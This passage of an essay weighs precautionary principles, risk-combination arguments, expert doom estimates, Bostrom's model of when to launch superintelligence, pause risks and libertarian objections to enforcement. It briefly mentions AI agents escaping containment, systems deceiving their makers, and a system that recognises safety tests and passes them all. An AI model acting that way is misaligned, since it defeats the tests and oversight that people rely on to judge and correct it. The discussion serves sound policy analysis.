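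The cautious option must also have a tolerable worst case. The worst case Ball feared was tyranny, which he thought licensing would make more likely. If enforcing a ban could start a nuclear war, maximin might not favour the ban either.

Other rules give more weight to what people lose by being cautious. Minimax regret, for example, picks the option that people would regret least if it turned out to be wrong. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a dying lake that a chemical might save. Losing the lake would be a loss of 12 units, and the chemical would do 5 units of harm to animals that drink the water. If the chemical is added and the lake dies anyway, the total loss is 17, compared with 12 if it is withheld, so maximin favors withholding it. But adding the chemical in vain loses only 5 units unnecessarily, while withholding it when it would have worked loses 7 (12 minus 5),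 so minimax regret favors adding it.

Minimax regret would probably favour a temporary halt to the development of superintelligence, since most people would regret a few lost years of progress less than extinction. A permanent ban is harder to justify by this rule, because humanity might lose all the benefits of a technology that would have been safe.

Some philosophers doubt that any one formula captures good sense about danger. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues against Gardiner that a handful of practices in navigation capture it better, and that nobody can rank those practices as weaker or stronger. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) shows how to give worst cases more weight without ignoring other outcomes. In the example of options A and B, someone who treated the 1% chance of the bad scenario as 10% would still choose B, by 14 to 6.9. This approach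 suits the patient with an incurable disease, who can give extra weight to extinction and still count the value of a cure.

### Ruin and recoverable loss

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a stricter rule, but only for actions suspected of risking severe harm to health or the environment worldwide. Under this rule, an action's supporters must show with near certainty that it is safe.

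Some losses can't be recovered. A gambler who bets a tenth of his savings each night can win back a week's losses, but one who bets everything has nothing left to bet after a single loss. Taleb and colleagues call unrecoverable losses "ruin" and point out that small risks of ruin add up. If an activity has a 1% chance of destroying civilisation each year, civilisation has a 37% chance of lasting a century and only a 5% chance of lasting three.

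This is a good argument against taking such a risk repeatedly, as companies might by releasing ever more powerful models. It is weaker against a one-time risk, especially if success would reduce other dangers. Bostrom hoped in 2002 that superintelligence would do so.

Taleb and colleagues also reject ordinary cost-benefit analysis for risks of ruin, because the loss may be infinite. But any chance of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite, so a one-in-a-billion risk would count as much as a 50% risk. Halting AI carries some risk of extinction too, for instance from a plague that AI could have helped to stop. Its expected loss would then also be infinite, and precaution would rule out both halting AI and developing it, which is the paralysis Sunstein describes. Treating extinction as an enormous but finite loss avoids this problem and still makes it far worse than any loss from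 which people can recover.

### More and Wood on how the risks combine

Max More and David Wood disagreed in June 2023 about how to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe. In his essay on existential opportunity, More listed conditions that must all hold for AI to destroy humanity. He took them from the writer Rohit Krishnan, who had modelled his own list on the Drake equation, an astronomer's way of estimating the number of detectable alien civilisations. The AI would have to:

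- have real intelligence;
- pursue goals of its own;
- be able to act in the world;
- be uncontrollable;
- be unique, with no rival AIs to oppose it;
- have an alien morality;
- improve itself;
- deceive people.

If the eight conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is about 0.4%. Krishnan's original list had a ninth condition, that the AI develops quickly, which would halve that chance.

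Wood objected that this calculation covers only one kind of disaster. An AI could also be misconfigured or hacked, have a design flaw, meet a situation its makers never expected, or interact badly with other AIs. Wood grouped the dangers into four families of failure and argued for adding their probabilities instead of multiplying them. If four independent routes to catastrophe each have a 5% chance, the chance of avoiding all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, which leaves about a 19% chance of catastrophe. Adding the figures gives 20%, which is slightly too high because it counts some cases more than once.

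Both results assume independence. An AI intelligent enough to improve itself is probably also better at deceiving people and harder to control, so if some of the conditions on More's list hold, the others become more likely. If the first has a 50% chance and each later one a 90% chance given those before it, the chance that all eight hold rises from 0.4% to about 24%.

Correlation has the opposite effect on Wood's calculation. If all four routes would open only where developers had failed at alignment, the disasters would be concentrated in the same worlds, so fewer worlds would suffer any. In the extreme case, the order of the two results reverses.

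| Calculation | Independent | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Eight conditions at 50% each, all needed | 0.4% | 50% |
| Four routes at 5% each, any one enough | 19% | 5% |

Krishnan assumed in *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it* that the conditions were independent, but conceded that at the extremes "all correlations go to 1". He was not very worried about the "multiple-stage fallacy", making an event look unlikely by dividing it into many steps and ignoring how each step affects the next. He thought people would allow for these connections when they chose their probabilities. They can do so only if they estimate the probability of each condition assuming the earlier ones hold, and someone who writes 50% beside every item has probably not done this.

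Some of More's conditions may not be necessary. Krishnan acknowledged the argument that several AIs might cooperate, in which case a dangerous AI need not be unique. A sufficiently powerful AI might also not need to deceive anyone. If the conditions are treated as independent, removing these two raises the result from 0.4% to 1.6%.

Wood's sum has a weakness too. It gives a high figure only if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, but he also wrote that humanity's end would come from adverse developments in two or more factors together. If a catastrophe required at least two of the four failures, each with an independent 5% chance, the total would fall from 19% to about 1.4%.

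More replied in a comment three days later. He said he had been uneasy about multiplying the probabilities, and that his essay had ended up presenting his own list of obstacles to disaster instead. He still thought multiplying mostly suited the scenario that most worries Yudkowsky, an AI that destroys humanity, but he agreed that Wood's additive approach "makes a lot of sense" for the full range of AI risks.

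A person can find a rogue AI implausible and still have reason to fear superintelligence. Nielsen argues that the basic danger is the power it would give people, including the power to create other dangerous technologies. A terrorist could use an obedient AI to design a plague even if the AI had neither goals of its own nor an alien morality.

Wood and More also disagreed about regulation. More had complained that precautionary rules forbid trial and error. Wood answered that regulators should distinguish "harm", which stays local, from "ruin", which is global. If a hospital's AI misreads some scans, patients may suffer, but doctors can find the fault and correct it everywhere. Wood would allow such errors because people learn from them. If an AI brought down civilisation, nobody could apply what they had learned, so he wanted careful investigation before anyone took that risk.

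Wood compared AI development to a journey towards rich land across a dangerous river. Travellers can look for a safer crossing or build a bridge, so they do not have to choose between turning back and plunging in. More denied that he had offered only those two choices, and said that none of Wood's suggestions for studying the danger conflicted with his own proposals.

### Pascal's wager and the need for evidence

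Anyone with enough imagination can describe almost any technology as a possible cause of ruin. Taleb and colleagues see genetically modified crops this way and would severely limit them, though farmers have grown such crops widely since the 1990s without a global disaster. If the mere possibility of ruin were enough to justify a ban, we would also have to forbid new vaccines, radio signals into space and most of modern biology.

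Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, as More did in his reply to Joy. The usual answer to Pascal is that a different god might punish people who believe only for a reward. Similarly, someone can always imagine a precaution causing a catastrophe. For example, a ban on superintelligence might leave humanity unable to deflect an asteroid. Imagined disasters therefore can't settle the choice, because they can support either side.

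Most defenders of precaution, like Gardiner, therefore require a realistic threat. The economist Alan Randall would also match the response to the evidence, so a faint but credible sign of danger might justify research or monitoring, while stronger evidence of a graver threat would justify stronger measures.

The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, shows how scientists can use evidence to answer a fear of ruin. Before it opened in 2008, some people worried that it would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been striking planets and stars with greater energy for billions of years without destroying them.

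Superintelligence has no safety record, let alone one spanning billions of years. That absence is not in itself evidence of danger, and Ball thought there was still no persuasive account of how AI would cause extinction. But the argument that AI is dangerous draws on observed failures, such as AI agents escaping containment, and leading developers are among those who take it seriously. The danger is therefore more than a bare possibility, though it is far from proven.

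### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and wrote a post accusing leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that the post drew more than 110 million views and that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly supported it. The table combines estimates from that article and Shapira's podcast.

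| Person | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball | About 0.01% | AI takes over and kills large numbers of people |
| Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist | 1–2% | "Doom", without a precise definition |
| Vitalik Buterin | 8–12% | "Doom", without a precise definition |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction caused by AI |
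| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Max Tegmark | Over 90% | Loss of control, if AI has no safety standards |

In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit on the subject. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, was 25%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

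These figures are judgements, not measurements, and they describe different events. People who think the danger is negligible rarely make a career of preventing it, so surveys of safety specialists are probably skewed towards high numbers. Some readers also suspected Anthropic of using fear as marketing, because it was weeks away from selling shares to the public. But a warning that a company's own product might kill everyone could frighten off investors and invite regulation.

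When estimates of a risk vary widely, a high estimate can dominate the average even if it is probably wrong. Suppose someone thinks Ball is nine times as likely to be right as Tegmark. Averaging their estimates with those weights still gives a risk of about 9%, nearly all of it from the small chance that Tegmark is right. Any confident alarmist could dominate the average in the same way, so people should give weight to an estimate only if it comes with good reasons.

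Axios compares a 10% estimate to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Tegmark's nuclear power example gives a more exact comparison. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, a hundred times the limit he cited for a reactor meltdown, which would leave nearly everyone alive.

With estimates like these, the standard of proof may matter more than who bears the burden. If regulators needed only reasonable suspicion, Hubinger's warning might justify restricting superintelligence even under More's proactionary principle. If they had to prove that a catastrophe was likely, they would probably fail. Developers would fail too if they had to prove safety, since Hubinger says that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. No company could qualify for Tegmark's licence,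 so it would work as a ban for now.

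## What waiting costs the people now alive

A ban on superintelligence until someone can show that it is safe might last for decades. In the meantime, people would keep dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence could perhaps have cured. Max More used an early version of this argument against Bill Joy in 2000. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) turned it into a mathematical model to work out how much risk is worth taking and how long people should wait for the risk to fall.

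Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, since about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. He compares AI development to heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do, because a person who refuses to play roulette loses nothing. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but will probably die within months without the operation. Waiting for a better surgeon might improve the odds of surviving the operation, but the patient might die before then.

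Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, in which the only effects that matter morally are those on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. In practice he counts only people alive today. He does not say this view is correct, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

### Launching now or never

Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

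(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success gave them only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would rise to 67%. Many expert estimates of the danger, including Hinton's 10–20%, are below both figures.

A gamble that raises life expectancy can still be a terrible idea. Bostrom notes that x, the risk in his formula, could also stand for the share of the population that dies. One reader pointed out that, under the same formula, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that he had not called a 97% risk acceptable, and that the simple model leaves out how gains and losses are distributed among people. Later versions of his model also account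 for people's dislike of large gambles.

### When waiting pays

People can also launch later, after researchers have made the technology safer. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before a launch, m1 the rate after a successful one, and P(t) the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens at time t. Life expectancy is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − P(t))/m1.

The first term is the number of years people can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times their life expectancy afterwards. Differentiating shows that waiting pays as long as the yearly fall in P is greater than

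m0(1 − P) − m1.

The first part of this expression is the loss from waiting a year, because some people die who would have benefited from a successful launch. The small deduction, m1, reflects the extra year people live before facing the risk of a launch. With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and P = 20%, the result is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or about 0.019. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only while research cuts the risk by more than about 1.9 percentage points a year.

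This agrees with the formula in Bostrom's Appendix A, where he assumes that research removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year. If r is the corresponding continuous rate, the best time to launch is when P has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). For a 10% yearly reduction, r is about 0.105 and the launch point is a risk of 18.6%. People who start at 20% should therefore wait about eight months. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times for other cases:

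| Yearly cut in remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and research is fairly slow. Very fast research soon removes most of the danger. If research makes no progress, waiting achieves nothing, so people facing an 80% risk would launch at once because 80% is below the 97% limit.

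The model probably overestimates how many people would die in the first years of waiting. A death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Bostrom gets the higher figure by assuming that people have the same chance of dying at every age, whereas most people alive today are at low risk now and will be at much higher risk later. Using 0.75% reduces the fall in risk needed to justify waiting from 1.9 percentage points a year to about 0.5. In the case where the best wait was eight months, it becomes roughly a decade, even allowing for the rise in death rates as people age. The 97% limit does not change, because it compares launching now with never launching.

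### Discounting and quality of life

Some people value benefits less the further away they are, which economists represent with a discount rate. At a rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. If the only choices are to launch now or never, the highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to about 44%. Discounting also lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

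The better life would be after the launch, the stronger the case for launching soon. If life would be twice as good, people with a 3% discount rate who face a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year should launch immediately. But this effect is limited, because people must survive the launch to enjoy the better life. With the same discount rate and yearly fall in risk, they should still wait whenever the risk is above about 34%, however good life would be afterwards.

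Most people would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them. Bostrom allows for this by making each additional year worth somewhat less than the one before. The best wait then becomes 1.1 years in the case that otherwise called for an immediate launch, and 8.4 years with a starting risk of 50%. The risk at launch is still 18% and 21% respectively, so even fairly cautious people would accept about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

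### Who can afford to wait

The best date differs from person to person. If the current risk of catastrophe is 20%, someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year should wait only if research will reduce the risk of catastrophe by about 8 percentage points in that year. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after success, so waiting another year would barely reduce their life expectancy.

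Poor and unhappy people may also have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain. Bostrom therefore thinks a policy giving extra weight to the worst-off would probably favour an earlier launch. The opposite view, that 70 years is a full life and the young have the strongest claim to reach it, would favour a later launch. He suspects that people find this view attractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

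The old and sick would also gain from better medicine without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if ageing slowed by 90% within five years, people could wait 50 years for safer AI with fewer deaths than ten years of waiting would bring now. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so the comparison between superintelligence and no cure for ageing leaves out an important alternative. Aguirre's Tool AI, for example, might speed up medical research without the same danger. Bostrom replied to readers that longevity medicine would justify a slower pace, but that progress in it had been slow.

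### Fast development, then a short pause

Bostrom advises developing AGI quickly, then pausing briefly before deploying it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the system itself to study. They could look for its flaws under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help make it safer. Progress would slow once they had solved the easier problems.

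In his main scenarios, research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, then at 25% a year for one year. Together these periods cut the risk almost in half, for example from 20% to about 10.5%. Five more years at 5% a year would lower it only to about 8%. If AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 20%, the best pause after it arrives is about nine months. If developers could choose how fast to reach AGI, they would do best to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

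This advice depends on the danger starting at deployment. If a system could escape containment, as OpenAI's much weaker agents did, or deceive its makers while they were still studying it, building it sooner would also bring the danger sooner. Yudkowsky's argument about having only one try would then apply to the laboratory experiments Bostrom relies on.

Bostrom also considers using safety tests to decide when to launch, instead of setting a date in advance. Developers would launch sooner if a system kept passing and later if it kept failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. But he assumes that a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, whereas a system that recognised the tests might pass all of them.

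### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom warns that a pause, or even a campaign for one, could make matters worse in many ways:

- If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help.
- Badly designed rules may add paperwork and slow useful products without reducing the real danger.
- Developers may move to less cooperative countries or work in secret, and an exemption for national security may shift research to the military.
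- Countries may cheat or start a conflict over accusations of cheating.
- Calls for a pause may draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify the race.
- Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends.
- People may remain exposed for longer to other dangers, including misuse of existing AI, that more advanced systems could reduce.
- An economic recession may make people more pessimistic and more likely to fight over resources.
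- Enforcement may require a powerful system of control and push the world towards totalitarianism.
- Some campaigners may become violent, and AI companies may respond to the campaign by sidelining safety researchers.
- If governments ignore the warnings and no disaster follows, people may stop listening to those who gave them.
- A temporary pause may become permanent.

No single pause would have all these effects. A weak one is more likely to drive research elsewhere, while a strict one is more likely to become permanent or oppressive. MIRI's draft treaty would limit progress in chips and algorithms during a halt, but doing so would require more intrusive enforcement. Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these failures is, and he acknowledges that even an unsuccessful campaign might bring more money for safety research.

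He argues that a pause might never end because the officials in charge would seldom be very old or very ill, so they would usually have a personal reason to wait. By the time they grew old, younger officials with the same reason might have replaced them.

Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading company uses its lead over its competitors to take extra precautions. This requires no new agency and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the current lead is only a few months, which would cover the period of fastest safety research in his model but little of the productive year after it. If American and Chinese companies were level, he would consider a short agreement to stop large training runs, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

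### Children, strangers and consent

In a comment on the online paper, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for relatives can favor haste as well as delay, since grandchildren might want to hurry to save a grandmother who might herself accept a delay to protect them. He also thought AI could help people understand the world, and said that the wish for humanity to continue belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk.

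The point about relatives is reasonable if everyone involved is already alive. Leaving out the wish for humanity to continue is more serious, because living people have that wish and a launch could end any chance of fulfilling it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, thought its moral view was unfit to guide society. He argued that earlier generations who followed it would have gambled humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live, and that they spend much less on preventing climate change, for example, than on services for the present population. Habryka agreed that people care less about future generations, but said this was very different from not caring whether humanity dies out. Another participant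 cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked a plain question did not consider extinction uniquely bad. The study suggests that the public may care less about extinction than Habryka thinks, but it doesn't show that people don't care at all.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He thinks requiring everyone's consent may be asking too much, since it would amount to a complete ban. He suspects that most ordinary people, if offered a 1,000-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse, would find the question absurd. His guess is consistent with FLI's poll, in which most Americans wanted to wait until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

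Kulveit had also complained that Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves the decision to a planner rather than the patient. Bostrom replied that a patient still needs to know the risks before deciding, and that his analysis can inform whoever makes the choice. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison still doesn't fit, because patients can refuse heart surgery, while someone who refuses superintelligence would still face the same risk as everyone else.

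Haggstrom also worries that politicians and company executives will treat the calculation as a recommendation. Bostrom states that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy, but he conceded to Kulveit that people might quote the paper as if they did.

### Counting future generations

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom reached almost the opposite conclusion by counting everyone who might ever live. Delay is still a loss on that view, since people who could have enjoyed a better future never do. But extinction would prevent all future lives, so even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

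Suppose that humanity, if it survives, will flourish for a billion years. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point then adds ten million years of flourishing on average, while a ten-year delay loses only ten. The deaths during those ten years would still be a tragedy, but they would hardly affect the total.

This way of counting can also lead to extreme demands. Haggstrom quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued reducing existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point at no less than a hundred times the value of a million human lives. A government that took this literally could justify enormous sacrifices by people alive today for a tiny and uncertain reduction in risk. In 2016, Haggstrom was already uneasy about politicians using such reasoning to guide policy.

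Person-affecting views are attractive partly because they avoid such demands, but they also have difficulties. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* explains that these views seem to allow parents to create a child whose life is barely good instead of a different child whose life would be wonderful. The first child has no complaint, because that child would otherwise never have existed. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, and others have designed versions of the view that avoid it.

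Most people probably give future generations some weight, but less than they give themselves and their families. One reader reran Bostrom's model assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the extinction risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait before launch rises from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch falls from nearly 19% to about 6%.

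## Whether a ban can be squared with individual liberty

Someone willing to wait 11 years for a safer superintelligence might still refuse to live under a government strong enough to make everyone else wait. Enforcing a worldwide ban requires inspectors who can look for violations anywhere and forces that can stop them. Libertarians fear that a government with these powers would be hard to remove and might do more harm than the technology it controlled.

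In his 2000 Extropy Institute reply to Joy, Max More called voluntary relinquishment a utopian fantasy and said that coerced relinquishment would produce a "frightening dystopia". Rulers who wanted to suppress knowledge had burned books, forbidden people to read dangerous ideas and put science under state control. More expected relinquishment to bring authoritarian rule and still fail, because people who ignored the law would have the technology anyway.

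Governments killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century. In The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, the libertarian writer Max Borders points out that no individual or company has killed nearly as many, and concludes that the state is the greatest existential threat. People can sometimes flee an ordinary tyranny, and rival countries can defeat or outlast it. A world government would have no rivals and leave nowhere to flee. If it became a permanent tyranny, it could ruin humanity's prospects, an outcome that the term "existential risk" covers. Prohibitionists therefore can't dismiss tyranny as a lesser danger, though people have recovered from tyrannies and could not recover from extinction.

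### Lerner on global governance

In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, Lerner (2018) develops the objection through the biblical story in which God stops people from building a tower to heaven by giving them different languages. Lerner, a law professor at George Mason University, thinks humanity is safer divided because voters can remove a national government but have no clear way to remove officials who claim to act for all mankind. Those officials would have ordinary human failings, and their noble mission might make them more willing to crush dissent. He considers a global Leviathan armed with modern technology a possible catastrophic risk in itself.

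He also fears that a single institution would settle on one view of the danger and stop listening to critics. In 1983, for example, a CIA analyst described the weaknesses that would soon bring down the Soviet Union, but few experts agreed. Separate groups are less likely to make the same mistake. If ten independent teams each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds.

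Dividing work among independent teams helps when one success is enough, as in the search for a vaccine, because each added team raises the chance that at least one succeeds. It also raises the chance that at least one fails, which is a reason for restraint when a single failure could be catastrophic. If ten independent teams each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 65%.

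Lerner's alternative is weak against superintelligence. He wants nations to keep control and scientists to adopt voluntary guidelines like those from Asilomar. But earlier in the article he doubts that scientists will voluntarily give up pioneering experiments when the rewards are enormous. He also assumes that individuals and small groups can do AI research cheaply and without attracting notice. That is still true of some research, but not of training the most capable models.

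### Thiel on fear and world government

The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, has made a religious version of the argument in lectures and interviews. The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror* reports that he calls himself a libertarian or classical liberal and describes the Antichrist as an evil tyrant of the end times. Thiel thinks this figure would win power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising safety. According to Lonsdale's sympathetic account, *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, he told the *New York Times* in 2025 that people's default answer to every existential risk was "one-world governance."

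The argument does not depend on the theology, because frightened people often give governments emergency powers, and governments are slow to return them. A danger to all of humanity could justify more power than any earlier emergency, and for longer. The risk that governments will abuse such power is a reason to limit what enforcers may do. It is not evidence that superintelligence is safe, because a tyrant can exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one.

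The UnPopulist objects that technology from Thiel's own companies helps build the intrusive state he warns against. Blaze Media's *A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse* doubts that a world tyrant would halt technology, since new inventions could make the regime stronger. Thiel sees the United States as both the main obstacle to a world state and the country best placed to become one.

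In an interview with Peter Thiel that The Singju Post transcribed, the interviewer quoted Nick Bostrom as saying that effective global governance is "what is needed" against global dangers. Thiel replied that the secular slogan "one world or none" and the religious question "Antichrist or Armageddon" are somehow the same. The quotation makes Bostrom sound like a campaigner for world government, but he did not campaign for it in the paper the quotation comes from.

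### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since people can't uninvent a technology.

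In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government could have closed every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would have guessed the secret, and foreign scientists would have found it too. It could have confiscated glass, but fragments would have remained everywhere. Even in his optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under constant surveillance without electricity. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but physicists did not know this in advance.

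The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

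- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball.

| Problem | Bostrom's example | What might prevent disaster |
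|---|---|---|
| A small group can cause mass destruction | The easily made nuclear bomb | Policing that stops attacks beforehand, in every country |
| A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate | Global governance |
| Many people gain from small harms that add up | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Global governance, and closer policing if the harms are hard to observe |
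| Careful people go ahead and turn out to be wrong | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth | More caution from everyone able to try it |

Giving up all technology would prevent these disasters, but Bostrom thinks it is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives would not help much, because a single murderer might be enough to cause a disaster. He concludes that only very effective preventive policing and strong global governance would give civilisation a general ability to survive black balls.

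Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might involve. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would examine the recordings, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. Bostrom worries that governments could not build such a system in time after a discovery, because they might have only hours or days of warning. They might therefore have to build it beforehand and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to use it.

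Bostrom says that his argument gives one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but that other considerations might outweigh it. He gives no overall verdict and does not recommend the Panopticon. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in certain biology laboratories and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

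He also places a race to build superintelligence in the second row of the table, among the dangers that come from powerful actors' incentives. Watching ordinary citizens would do little to reduce that danger, because the builders would be companies and states. If a small group could afford to build a superintelligence, the danger would move to the first row, and Bostrom's case for watching everyone would apply.

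### Nielsen's criticisms

Nielsen (2023) takes the danger seriously in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, where he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown. But a little oxygen and an intense spark might ignite the sand, and the burning magnesium would release more oxygen from the air and spread the fire across the planet. The inhabitants would think this absurd until they understood the chemistry, and by then anyone could start such a fire. Nielsen has checked the chemistry only roughly, but the example shows why the absence of earlier disasters offers limited reassurance.

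He is much less convinced by the remedy. He doubts that escaping destruction would be worth living under Big Brother, and suspects that there are other ways out, although he doesn't say which is most promising. He also points out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might ever develop, and even a cheap invention that wiped everyone out would not show that such a disaster had been nearly inevitable. Bostrom's reason for more surveillance is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable. A permanent loss of privacy is a lot to accept for protection against a danger whose probability nobody can estimate.

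Nielsen asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing people at least as much liberty as they have today. He is encouraged that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet seems to have done little harm. But a government with access to the same information could use it to arrest people, which Apple can't do. Bostrom similarly suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system. That would make abuse harder as long as the bodies stayed independent, but a determined government could try to undermine their independence. Nielsen is extremely uneasy that answering technological dangers with more technology shifts power towards the people who design it.

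### Nozick on imposing risk

Libertarians have reason to restrict dangerous activities because they believe that people have rights against being harmed. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known philosophical defence of a minimal state, Robert Nozick asked how these rights apply to actions that might harm someone but probably won't.

A rule against imposing any risk without consent would forbid nearly everything people do, since every driver has a small chance of killing a pedestrian and every aeroplane might fall on someone's house. Yet if I may not kill you without your consent, it seems I may not risk killing you either. Nozick saw that theories of natural rights offer no principled way to say how small a risk must be before it is acceptable.

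Nozick considered three ways to treat a risky action. Society could forbid it, allow it if those harmed receive compensation, or allow it if everyone exposed to the risk receives compensation. Paying only the victims is often the most practical choice, and ordinary liability law works this way. But Nozick noticed that it fails for harms people dread. If anyone could break your arm as long as they paid you fully, you would live in fear even if nobody ever touched you, and nobody would pay you for the fear. He thought this was a reason to forbid some acts outright.

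Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety may owe compensation to those they restrict. Suppose a community forbids someone with epilepsy to drive, although that person might never have had an accident. Driving is an ordinary and important part of people's lives, so the community should make up for the disadvantage, for example by helping to pay for taxis. It would owe nothing to someone it stopped from playing Russian roulette on strangers.

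### When everyone is exposed

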